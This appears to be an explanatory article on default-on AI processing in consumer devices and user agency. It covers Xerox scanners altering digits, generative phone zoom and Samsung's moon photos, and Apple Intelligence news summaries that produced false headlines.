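# Silent AI processing switched on by default in consumer devices, and what it does to user agency

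## What is silent AI processing, and what does it do to a user's choices?

In silent AI processing, software alters photographs, recordings, messages or news alerts without the user asking it to and without telling them. Phones, computers, televisions and online platforms do this, usually through features that the manufacturer or platform has switched on by default. Most of the changes are small, and many people would choose them if asked. But some change what a picture shows or what a message means, so a person may act on something false without any reason to suspect it.

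An early, well-documented example involves office scanners. They used no AI in today's sense, which makes it easier to follow what went wrong.

### The Xerox scanners

On 24 July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that scans, copies and prints, had changed numbers in a construction plan scanned by a company. The plan gave each room's floor area in a small box. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the plainly larger room next to it as 14. The digits were sharp and neatly placed but wrong, Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. A cost table from some weeks earlier had an 85 where the paper original had a 65, an error noticed only because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order. One model of scanner made the same mistakes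 on every run, while another made different ones each time.

The fault lay in how the machine compressed the image, not in text recognition, which was switched off. The software cut the page into small patches, roughly one for each character, and grouped the patches that looked alike. It stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. A page with three hundred sixes then needs only one picture of a six, which makes the file very small. But a 6 and an 8 in small type can look similar enough to be grouped together, and a stored 8 can then replace a 6. The wrong 8 looks as crisp as any other 8 on the page because it is a copy of one, so the page shows none of the blur or blotches that usually reveal heavy compression.

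JBIG2, the image format involved, lets software store the difference between each reused patch and the original, then use it to restore the right shape. Kriesel inferred that Xerox had left this step out.

Xerox's account of the problem changed several times within a week. The support staff Kriesel first contacted had never heard of it. On 6 August Francis Tse, a principal engineer at the company, pointed to a warning beside the quality settings in the machine's web interface that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals" at the "normal" setting. He recommended the factory setting, "higher". The next day, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin assured customers that they would see no substitutions at the factory setting. Two days later, as he wrote in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel produced wrong digits at that setting,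 for which he knew of no warning in the manuals or menus. On 11 August Dastin withdrew the assurance and blamed a software bug. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines.

Xerox released the first patches on 22 August and the last on 10 October (*Scanning Software Patches Ready*, 2013), and customers had to install them or arrange for a technician to do it. Xerox sold through dealers and had no central list of buyers, so nobody could tell how many machines were patched. In March 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security barred federal agencies from using this kind of pattern matching for legally significant scans. The ban covered even the variant with the correction step (Johnson, *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, 2015).

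### Four questions about a change

Silent processing is a change that software makes to a user's content, or to what the user sees, without a request and without a notice at the time. The timing matters because users can miss a warning that appears elsewhere. Xerox had printed warnings about the "normal" setting in manuals of some 300 pages and in a menu that administrators use, but the person scanning a building plan saw neither.

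Four questions separate the ways in which such a change can escape a person's control:

1. Did the user ask for it?
2. Did anyone tell the user about it?
3. Can the user see it in the result?
4. Can the user undo it?

Nobody using the scanner had asked it to change any digits. Whether anyone had asked for the strong compression is less clear, and depends on what a default is. A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. (An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature runs until the user turns it off.) According to a question-and-answer sheet from Xerox (2013), only an administrator could change the scanner's settings permanently, while anyone else could change them for a single job. At the company where Kriesel found the fault, somebody must have chosen "normal" at some point. It then became the default for everyone else in the building,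 whatever the factory had intended, and experiments have measured how much people tend to leave defaults alone. Xerox's managers agreed with Kriesel that the name "normal" might mislead, as he recounts in *Conference call with Xerox*.

Automated systems differ in how much they tell the user. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation, which are reproduced in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems. At the seventh level the computer acts and then informs the human, and at the eighth it does so only if asked. The Xerox warning was close to the eighth level, since an administrator could read it by opening the right menu. The "higher" setting had no warning at all.

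To find the change, a person had to compare the scan with the paper digit by digit or happen to notice an implausible number. Nobody could undo it from the file alone, because the file held the substitute patch and not the original shape. A new scan could help if the paper still existed and the machine had been repaired. During the conference call, Kriesel told Xerox that if he declared such a document incorrect, nobody could prove him wrong, and Tse agreed. Kriesel then argued that every scan of this type lacks legal value, even if it has no errors. He called his legal assessment amateurish, but the German ban suggests that the worry was sound.

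User agency is a person's ability to decide what happens to their content and what is sent in their name. It requires knowing about a change and being able to refuse or undo it. The term needs a narrow definition because researchers have used it to mean many things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from three decades of research on how people use computers. Few of the papers defined agency or autonomy, and many used the two words interchangeably. In some, the terms referred to the feeling of having caused an outcome, in others to a person's actual influence over a situation, and in others to an outcome that fits the person's values.

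Silent processing can reduce people's influence over a result while leaving them feeling in control. Someone who presses a button and receives a clean copy of an invoice feels entirely in charge, even though the machine has altered its contents. Studies that ask people whether they feel in control are therefore a poor way to detect the problem. The four questions concern influence, and a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an undo button is of little use to people who don't know that anything has changed, and people who are notified of a change still can't reverse it without one.

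### Where silent processing runs

Scanners are a small part of silent AI processing. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes how a phone camera starts recording frames when the user opens the camera app, before they press the shutter, and merges several into the saved picture. Phone keyboards use language models to correct typing errors and suggest the rest of a phrase, which the textbook chapter *Automation* gives as an example of software taking over part of a task. Other products process sound, video and incoming text.

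| Where | What the software changes | Whose content | Who sees or hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone camera | Merges frames; adjusts light, colour and sharpness | The photographer's | The photographer and anyone who receives the picture |
| Keyboard | Corrects words, proposes phrases | The writer's | The recipient, and the writer on rereading |
| Call audio | Removes background sound, reshapes the voice | The speaker's | The listener, but not the speaker |
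| Video platform | Sharpens and cleans uploaded video | The uploader's | The platform's viewers |
| Notification screen | Shortens or combines alerts | A news outlet's or a friend's | The phone's owner |
| Mail program | Sorts or summarises messages | The sender's | The recipient |
| Television | Inserts computed frames to smooth motion | The film-maker's | The household |

The first four rows cover things a person makes, and the last three cover things a person receives. When a device alters something a person makes, it puts their reputation at risk, because others take the altered picture or sentence as theirs and hold them to it. The maker at least knows what the original was like, though on a call they never hear what the other side hears. When a device alters something a person receives, the reader usually has no original to compare it with, and the author doesn't know an altered version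 exists. For example, a phone has condensed a news alert into a false statement, an error that misleads the reader and embarrasses the newspaper.

Silent processing of online video can affect both the people who upload it and the people who watch it. In 2025 YouTube used AI tools to sharpen and clean some videos without the uploaders' or viewers' knowledge, as Koskie (2025) reported in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*. The uploaders lost a say over their own work, and the viewers were judging real people by pictures those people had not approved. Koskie also lists earlier cases. In 2021 some Android users of TikTok found that the app had applied a beauty filter to their posts without being asked. In 2018 new iPhones smoothed the skin in portraits. Apple reversed the change and, like Xerox, attributed it to a mistake, calling it a bug. Until somebody notices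 such a change, it makes little difference to the person in the picture whether the manufacturer intended it.

### Filtering and generating

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, which a computer has adjusted until the program's outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so reading the code doesn't show what it will do with a particular face or sentence. A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that writes, rewrites and summarises by predicting words.

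Trained models can filter content or generate it. A filter might remove grain from a picture, cut the hum from a recording or hold back half of the day's alerts. It can destroy important information, but whatever remains comes from the input. A generative model computes what is likely, given the input and the examples it learned from, so its output may contain an eyelash or a claim that was not in the input. Some phone cameras now add visual detail in this way.

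The Xerox scanners fell between the two. Every patch they printed came from the page itself, yet their errors were clean, plausible and false, like generative ones. *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras* (Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google camera system that also matches patches. It takes a burst of frames, picks a sharp one as the reference, and merges in a patch from another frame only when the two look alike. The engineers accepted that some areas would stay grainier because the software leaves noise in the picture when a match is doubtful, but a viewer can see that noise. The patches also come from the same part of the same scene a fraction of a second apart, whereas the scanners could take them from anywhere on the page.

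### The case for not asking

Most people want a good photograph but don't want to learn how the phone made it. Hasinoff and colleagues made it a design principle that the camera should improve the picture automatically, with no settings to adjust and no need for the user to understand the method. For each photograph, their software determines how far to underexpose by comparing the scene with about 4,500 labelled examples. It also determines how many frames to take (up to eight), which of the first three is sharpest, which patches to merge and how much to lighten the shadows. The picture is ready in about four seconds. Few photographers could make these choices themselves, and people taking casual photographs wouldn't want to. There is also no unprocessed photograph to use instead, because the sensor's readings need conversion before anyone can look at them.

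Even the scanner's compression had legitimate uses. In a reply to a reader, Dastin named storing large numbers of low-quality images and sending images from remote places with little bandwidth, in cases where a wrong character would do no harm.

The Google engineers, however, considered their silent method fit to be the default only if the picture was faithful to the scene, free of artefacts and never worse than a conventional photograph. Xerox's "normal" setting would have failed the requirement to be faithful.

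A device can also take a middle course between asking about everything and hiding everything. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects the assumption behind Sheridan and Verplank's scale that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman holds that actions should be reversible and that the machine should give feedback on what it is doing. The book's example is the phone camera, which adjusts focus and exposure by itself but shows a live preview, lets the user touch the point to focus on and allows corrections afterwards. This example is weaker than it looks, because the preview in Google's 2016 system came from separate hardware and looked different from the saved photograph, as Hasinoff and colleagues acknowledged. Later corrections also usually start from a picture that the software has already finished.

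Shneiderman also quotes an IBM guideline, "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI", when discussing the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it. The case supports a narrower rule, that people affected by an automatic system need to know that it exists and how to stop it. Taken literally, IBM's guideline would make the AI processing in nearly every phone photograph unethical.

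How much notice users need depends on the content. Kriesel could think of only two remedies for the scanners. Xerox could remove the compression method, or it could watermark each page for later readers and make the user dismiss a warning for every file. A warning each time is reasonable on a machine that copies invoices and building plans, but on a phone that merges frames for every picture, most people would probably be dismissing it unread within a day.

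## How does a phone make a photograph, and when does it invent detail?

A phone camera's small lens and sensor gather little light, so software compensates. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, say that more than 90% of photographs are taken with smartphones, and argue that modern phones compute pictures instead of taking them as older cameras did. Most of this processing cleans up and combines light that reached the sensor, but some newer software also adds detail that the sensor never recorded.

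### The steps in order

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software in a camera that turn sensor readings into the finished picture. Manufacturers publish few technical details and the order varies between phones, but a picture usually goes through steps like these:

1. Burst capture. The camera records several frames in quick succession.
2. Alignment and merging. Software shifts the frames until each object sits in the same place in all of them, then combines them.
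3. Noise removal. Software smooths the remaining speckle by comparing each pixel with similar ones nearby. Fine texture, such as the weave of a jacket, can disappear along with the speckle.
4. White balance. Software estimates the colour of the light and scales red, green and blue to match, so that a white wall looks white under a yellow lamp.
5. Tone mapping. A scene can have a wider range of brightness than a screen can show, so software lightens the shadows and holds back the highlights.
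6. Sharpening. Software raises the contrast along edges. A blurred letter gets a harder outline but keeps its shape.
7. Scene recognition. A trained model classifies what is in the picture, and the camera adjusts its processing to suit.
8. Digital zoom. Software cuts out the middle of the picture and enlarges it.

Scene recognition is the only step here that depends on what the picture shows. Samsung's *How does the Scene Optimizer improve photos?* lists twenty scenes that its older phones recognise, such as food, waterfalls and text, and ten more for the Galaxy S10, including shoes, babies and cats. Scene Optimizer makes dark scenes brighter, food tastier-looking and landscapes more vivid, according to Sammy Fans' *One UI 6.1* (2024). Someone looking at such a picture of a second-hand sofa might misjudge its colour, but the picture would still show its real shape.

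### What merging can recover

Noise is the random error in each pixel, and it is worst in dim light. If a pixel's true brightness is 100, three frames might record 109, 94 and 102. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when software averages the frames.

Suppose the errors in different frames are independent and each has a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then σ² for one frame and Nσ² for the sum of N frames. To get the average, we divide the sum by N, which divides the variance by N² and leaves σ²/N. The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√N.

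Merging nine frames leaves a third of the noise in a single frame. Google's 2016 system merged up to eight, which could leave about 35% if every part of every frame matched well enough to merge. Halving the noise left after nine frames takes 36 frames, and people and cars move during the longer capture.

Averaging only removes errors that change from frame to frame. If the lens is too small to separate two strokes of a distant letter, it blurs them together in every frame, so averaging a hundred frames leaves them blurred.

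Merging can still recover some real detail. A hand is never quite still, so each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, often less than a pixel apart. Software can place these samples on a finer grid than the sensor's. Pixel phones sharpen zoomed pictures this way up to 30x, according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*. According to SamMobile, the Galaxy S26 Ultra's 24-megapixel mode merges pictures of different resolutions, combining a 50-megapixel picture with a 12-megapixel one that is itself made from several frames.

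### Where invention enters

At long zoom, merging frames can't supply all the detail a full-size photograph needs. The Pixel 10 Pro's longest lens magnifies 5x and has a 48-megapixel sensor, according to Google's *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*. At 100x, the picture comes from a twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or one four-hundredth of its area, which is about 120,000 pixels. Merging a burst reduces the noise in those pixels, but many different scenes could have produced them, and a full-size photograph has to show one of those scenes.

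The software's output depends on how engineers trained it. During training, a computer adjusts the model to minimize the loss, a number that measures how bad an output is.

The simplest choice is squared error, which compares the output with the true picture pixel by pixel. Suppose a blurred patch is equally likely to be an 8 or a B. The top left corner has ink in a B and bare paper in an 8. If ink is 1 and paper is 0, outputting a value *a* there gives an average squared error of ½(1 − *a*)² + ½*a*². The error is ½ for pure ink or pure paper and reaches its minimum of ¼ at 0.5, so training pushes the model towards mid-grey. The character comes out sharp where the 8 and the B agree and grey where they differ. If nine in ten such patches in the training data were 8s, the corner would come out at 0.1, which is nearly white.

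The result is an ugly smudge, but anyone looking at it can tell that the character is uncertain. People don't want smudges in their photographs, so engineers have turned to losses that reward realism. A perceptual loss runs the output and the true picture through another trained network and compares the edges and textures it detects. An adversarial loss comes from a network trained alongside the model to tell the model's outputs from real photographs. Both losses penalise the smudge, because real characters have clean edges. A crisp B looks realistic even if the sign had an 8 on it. Engineers can combine these losses with squared error, so that faint clues in the input still influence the output. But the model produces a crisp character even when the input has no such clues.

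*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucinated" for plausible content that a model adds to a photograph but the sensor did not record. Four of the five researchers worked at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto during the project, one as an intern. In their account, the early steps in the image signal processor (ISP) mostly recover the signal and seldom add such content. The risk is greatest near the end, in AI-based zoom and the brightening of dark pictures.

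For ordinary photographs, Masud and colleagues used a public enlarging model with two versions. Its makers trained the first with a reconstruction loss, which, like squared error, rewards closeness to the true picture. They then trained it further with an adversarial loss to produce the second. The researchers treated the first version's output as authentic and looked at what the second changed. In one photograph a person's brown eyes turned green, and in another the strap of a bag vanished. The researchers also show an enhanced face in which the gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth have changed.

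The processing also distorted text. On one licence plate an R became an A, an M became an N, and an 8 looked like a B. On another, "GQB" became "608". Brightening a photograph taken in the dark made it look better, but a scanner could no longer read the QR code in it. Anyone who tries to scan the code will notice that failure, whereas a wrong licence plate still looks like a normal one.

The most convincing example is a line of print that the researchers photographed twice. In the distant shot, enhancement turned "mail" into "mall". The unenhanced close-up confirmed that the printed word was "mail".

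These examples show that the errors happen, but not how often they happen on phones. Pictures from inside a phone's ISP are hard to obtain, so Masud and colleagues tested public models on public datasets, and they chose some of the text examples by hand. They consider most hallucinated content harmless, such as a crisper edge or a slightly different wall texture. They mainly wanted to draw attention to a problem they think is widely overlooked, and they also offer a way to recover the picture as it was before the model changed it.

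### The Samsung moon pictures

Public argument about invented detail began with photographs of the moon. Samsung introduced a 100x "Space Zoom" with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020, and from the S21 series onwards its Scene Optimizer could recognise the moon. According to Android Authority (2023), SamMobile reported in 2021 that Samsung was overlaying textures from sharper pictures. A test by the magazine *Input* the same year found that AI was crucial but that the phone really was photographing the moon, according to 9to5Google.

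In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, and enlarged the result four times (Wccftech's *Samsung’s Moon Shots Using The Company’s ‘Space Zoom’ Technology Are Fake*). The user then displayed the image on a computer monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* reported that the phone's picture had detail that was not visible on the screen.

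Samsung replied within days. It told PetaPixel that the camera "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo" and that users could turn Scene Optimizer off. A longer explanation from Samsung (2023) sets out the steps:

- A model trained on pictures of the moon, from full to crescent, finds the moon in the frame and marks the area it occupies.
- The camera adjusts the brightness. In the early evening this makes the sky around the moon darker than it really was.
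- At 25x zoom or higher, the camera merges more than ten frames to reduce noise.
- A "detail enhancement engine", also a trained network, removes the remaining noise and enhances the detail further.

Merging frames can't explain the Reddit result, because the monitor showed the same blurry disc in every frame. Sharpening can't explain it either. Software can partly reverse a blur, but it can't recover the detail lost when a picture is shrunk. Even if the moon had filled the picture's full width of 170 pixels, each pixel would have covered about 20 kilometres of the lunar surface. Any finer feature in the phone's picture must have come from what the network had learned.

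The test doesn't prove that Samsung pasted in a stored photograph, though many people thought it did. The moon always shows nearly the same face to the Earth, so a network trained on many pictures of it can store that face in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and reproduce it without a picture file. Samsung's denial can therefore be true. The distinction is important to an engineer, but either way the phone's owner gets craters that the camera did not record.

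The test also doesn't show that photographs of the real moon are false. The real moon gives the lens far more detail than a blurred disc does. For *Moon shots Photo/scene-optimizer vs Pro modes* (2024), MitchG photographed the moon twice within five minutes, once with Scene Optimizer and once in the phone's manual mode. The manual picture had more grain but comparable detail. One owner's pair of pictures is weak evidence, but it fits the *Input* test. Ibreakphotos was also more careful than many of the headlines. In the Reddit post, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023), Ibreakphotos allowed that the pictures were not necessarily fabrications but added "neither are they entirely genuine".

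The moon is about the safest subject for this kind of software because it hardly changes, so learned detail will usually be right. The Reddit user had to make a fake moon to show that the phone was adding detail. Samsung promised to improve Scene Optimizer to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it, and a Samsung support page repeated the promise in April 2024. Such an improvement would stop the Reddit test from revealing added detail, but it need not change how the phone processes photos of the real moon.

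The same month, PetaPixel reported that another Reddit user had posted a zoomed photograph in which what looked like Korean or Chinese characters had replaced the windows of a distant building. A model that sharpens text might turn rows of small dark rectangles into characters, but nobody established which settings were on, so the cause remains unknown.

### Generative zoom on current phones

In 2023, this kind of processing worked only on photos of the moon, according to PetaPixel. In August 2025, Google released the Pixel 10 Pro, which applies a generative model to almost anything the user photographs at more than 30x zoom. Google first called the feature Pro Res Zoom and later shortened the name to Pro Zoom without changing how it works, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro’s 100x Zoom Branding With New Name*.

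Google says openly in *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* that the software uses the few shapes and colours in the distant image and then "fills in the rest of the missing information". The article describes the added details as ones that the sensor couldn't physically capture. Google's wording is less exact in *My 10 favorite things about the new Pixel 10 Pro XL*, which says the model will "bring back crisp details", as if the camera had recorded them and then lost them.

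The Pixel uses a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add more and more noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then generate a new picture from pure noise or clean up a poor one, as the Pixel does. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) describes an experiment, run outside the phone's camera, in which a diffusion model enlarged the same low-resolution face threefold in eight separate runs with identical settings. The results looked like eight slightly different people, with different eyes, eyebrows and hairlines, so at most one could have been right.

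Google does not apply the model to people, and PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found the same restriction on this year's phone. The restriction is sensible, but it does not cover signs and licence plates, where Masud and colleagues found their most troubling errors. The reviewer found that the Pixel 11 Pro turned text too small to read into nonsense shapes, which are safer than a wrong word because nobody will act on them.

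Results on other subjects vary. Android Authority reported that one early sample at 100x showed a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine that was not attached to the wing. In a later test by the same site, a stain on the wall of a Phoenix hotel kept the shape and colour it had in the unenhanced version, and the reviewer found the old accusations about moon pictures "rather silly now". Google recommends the feature for landscapes and landmarks, and for wildlife at around 30x to 60x, since fur is harder to generate convincingly than brick.

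The Pixel 11 Pro, which went on sale in August 2026, extends the zoom range to 120x. Boone and Rathi (2026) add in a footnote to *The Pixel 11 series* that results "may vary". At 120x, the phone makes the picture from about 83,000 of the telephoto sensor's 48 million pixels, about a third fewer than at 100x, so the model supplies more of the detail.

Other manufacturers describe their methods less clearly. Samsung's current flagship, the Galaxy S26 Ultra, also reaches 100x from a 5x lens, using what Samsung's *Galaxy S26 Series* calls "AI-driven zoom processing". That phrase could cover a model that cleans up the picture or one that generates new detail. Phones from Oppo and OnePlus use AI to fill in missing detail at extreme distances, according to Android Authority.

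Apple's zoom has a shorter range. The iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, has a 4x lens with a 48-megapixel sensor and offers 8x zoom of "optical quality", according to Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications*. At 8x the phone can use the middle quarter of the sensor, which has enough pixels to fill a 12-megapixel picture without generating any. Digital zoom continues to 40x, where the picture covers only about 480,000 of the sensor's pixels. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) credits a "new computational imaging pipeline" with sharper pictures from the main camera but does not explain how the zoom produces detail. The phone also has an opt-in mode that saves a signed reference picture, developed from the sensor data, for comparison with the ordinary one.

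### What runs by default, and what the user can turn off

Keuper and Keuper point out that phones merge and enhance pictures by default, and that users can only partly control this, especially in poor light. Some controls switch off a whole feature, while others only change its strength.

| Processing | Runs without a request? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, noise removal, white balance and tone mapping | Yes | Use manual controls, which cover only some of it |
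| Samsung's general picture optimisation | Yes | Choose Maximum, Medium or Minimum |
| Samsung's Scene Optimizer, including the moon | Apparently yes | Turn it off in the camera settings |
| Pro Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro | Yes, above 30x, once the phone has the model | Stay at 30x or below, or use the second picture |

Samsung doesn't say in its published explanations of the moon pictures whether Scene Optimizer is on by default. But the company told PetaPixel that turning it off disables "automatic detail enhancements", which suggests that it is. An owner who wanted to turn it off would first have to know that a setting called "Scene Optimizer" affects the detail in moon pictures.

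The more general optimisation setting has no "off", as K3n0b1 (2024) complained in *"Intelligent" Optimisation* on Samsung's user forum. K3n0b1 used the phone for business pictures and found that processing spoiled them even at the minimum setting. According to Sammy Fans, at that setting the phone does not optimise pictures after taking them. Both accounts could be right, because a phone also processes a picture while taking it. Samsung's separate Camera Assistant settings include an option to soften photographs, but the default is sharp, detailed texture (Samsung's *Camera Assistant*).

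The Pixel's zoom gives users more control than Samsung's moon feature. According to Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet*, a Pixel 10 Pro needs a separate model to zoom past 30x, which is preinstalled on some phones and must be downloaded on others. Each press of the shutter above 30x then saves two pictures, one enhanced with generative AI and one without. The phone also records the use of AI in the file's metadata, as Android Authority notes. The phone doesn't ask before each picture, but the user can compare the two versions and keep the one without generative AI. With Samsung's moon feature, as the company described it in 2023, an owner who wanted to avoid the enhancement had to turn off Scene Optimizer before taking the picture.

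### Does predicted detail differ in kind?

Isaac Reynolds, the Pixel camera's product manager, doesn't consider generative zoom entirely new. Phone cameras have used algorithms to improve detail for years, while engineers have removed the flaws those algorithms introduced. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," Reynolds said in an interview reproduced in The Verge Today's *Google pixel 10 pro res zoom ai*.

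There is a good argument for this view, because even a plain digital photograph consists largely of estimated values. On a typical colour sensor, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. The image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, so two-thirds of the colour values in a full-resolution picture are estimates. White balance is also estimated, because the camera does not measure the light source directly. Few people would call these pictures fake. Keuper and Keuper conclude that researchers need a new definition of a "real" image, partly because some detectors of AI-generated pictures do worse on unedited phone photographs.

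Google takes the opposite side in its marketing, which says the zoom is no longer just about enhancing photographs but about "intelligently creating them". AppleInsider, a site devoted to a competitor's products, cites the novelist John Scalzi, who titled a post on the subject "Pictures, Not Photos". The site goes further than Google, and too far, when it claims that beyond 30x the phone no longer captures reality. The stain on the hotel in Phoenix was there, and the enhanced picture shows it in the right place. The large shapes and colours in these pictures come from the scene, but the fine detail is in doubt.

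A better test for invented detail is whether it would have been different if the scene had been different. Demosaicing does well on this test because a different letter on a sign would change the nearby pixels, and therefore the estimates. Its errors are usually thin fringes of false colour, not new letters. A generative model can fail the test completely. If a blurred patch of a number plate fits both "GQB" and "608", the model may print "608" whichever is on the plate, and that part of the picture then contains no information about the car. The Reddit user ran this test by replacing the moon with a blurred copy, and the phone's picture did not change to match.

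On this view, using AI does not determine whether a picture is faithful. A trained network that removes noise can pass the test, and the Xerox scanners failed it without any generative model. Reynolds is right that generative zoom belongs to a long line of algorithms, but the detail it generates hides where the information ran out, which viewers can see in a blurry enlargement.

Some pictures are harder to classify. When a Pixel 10 detects a group photograph, a feature called Auto Best Take looks through up to 150 frames for one in which everyone looks good. If it can't find one, it blends several, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. The result may show everyone smiling at once when they never did, even if each smile is genuine. This hardly matters for a family album, but it would if the picture had to show how people reacted at a particular moment.

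## What goes wrong when a phone summarises news and messages unasked?

A phone can also alter what other people send to its owner. In October 2024 Apple launched notification summaries as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. A language model on the phone condenses alerts that pile up on the lock screen into a line or two. Apple (2024) said this helps users scan long or stacked notifications for key details, such as those from a busy group chat. The feature also summarised alerts from news apps, and its errors there became public within weeks.

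### From launch to suspension

On 21 November 2024 an iPhone combined three New York Times alerts into one that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but he had not been arrested. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative site ProPublica, posted a screenshot. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* notes that the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot and that the New York Times declined to comment.

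In December, in the week Apple Intelligence reached the UK, it produced an alert under the BBC News name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, and later that month the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called for the feature's removal. "Facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice," said Vincent Berthier, who heads its technology desk, in Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024).

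Two more false alerts followed within hours of each other on 3 January 2025. One said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only won his semi-final. The other, sent to some BBC Sport app users, said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay (BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*).

Apple replied to the BBC that month that the feature was optional and still in beta, and promised an update to make clear when AI had written an alert. In City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*, the BBC called for more urgent action because some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting. The technology site Six Colors (2025) called a warning label "an easy band-aid" and urged Apple to turn the feature off if it could not do better. After another error, this time in a summary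 of a Washington Post alert, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The public received this change on 27 January 2025 with iOS 18.3, which also put the remaining summaries in italics.

Reporters Without Borders wanted the suspension to last until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. In the same article, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute explains that companies have no systematic way to guarantee this apart from human oversight. Newspapers don't meet this standard either, but they can print corrections, whereas the BBC had no means of correcting Apple's mistakes.

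### What was on by default

The update that suspended news summaries also changed the default for Apple Intelligence as a whole. In iOS 18.1 and 18.2, users could opt in through a prompt after installation. From iOS 18.3 it was enabled automatically, and anyone who didn't want it had to turn it off in the settings, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable*.

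The people who saw the false alerts in December had accepted Apple Intelligence at some point, and Apple was right to call it optional. But they had agreed to a large bundle of features, which is very different from asking their phones to rewrite a BBC headline.

Whether iOS 18.3 turned on the summaries themselves is less certain. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* describes a setup screen for summaries in both 18.2 and 18.3. In release notes reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025), Apple also promised that news summaries would return for "users who opt-in".

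News summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached the public that autumn. After installing the test version, users saw a screen where they could accept or refuse summaries for each category of app (MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). A red warning on the screen read, "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The first summarised group of news alerts came with two buttons, Turn Off and Continue. Later news summaries each kept the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", while summaries from other kinds of app were marked only by italics (9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*).

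iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* gives a different account, in which news summaries turn on automatically once the user enables Apple Intelligence. The accounts would agree if the setup screen appeared with news already selected, but that is a guess.

In iOS 27, the current version, the notification settings have a main switch for summaries and a list where the user picks which apps to include. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to turn summaries on and off but doesn't state whether a new phone comes with them switched on.

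The red warning is better than the one Xerox put in its scanner menus, because the person who will read the summaries sees it. But readers still have to check the summaries themselves, and the warning appears during setup, perhaps months before a summary that needs checking.

### How a warrant became an arrest

The Netanyahu alert shows how a summary can go wrong. A reporter wrote an article about the court's decision, and the newspaper condensed it into an alert. The phone then grouped this alert with two others, about the actor Jussie Smollett's overturned conviction and the politician Matt Gaetz's withdrawal from consideration for a post. The model summarised each story in a short phrase, separated by semicolons, and reduced the court's decision to two words.

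The summary "Netanyahu arrested" left out the court and the warrant, turning permission for an arrest into an arrest that had happened. Lack of space can't fully explain the error, because "Netanyahu faces arrest" is only one word longer and roughly true. Language models tend to produce probable wording, and a name followed by "arrested" is very common in news. That probably contributed, though nobody outside Apple can trace why the model produced those words.

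Other errors follow the same pattern. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* gives a first-hand example of a summary about a "vaccine lawyer" helping to pick health officials, when the story concerned an anti-vaccine lawyer. The Littler alert left out "semi-final". Each time, the model dropped a qualifier that the meaning depended on. Headlines are full of such words because editors have already cut everything they could. The Mangione alert was worse because it reported an event that had not happened at all.

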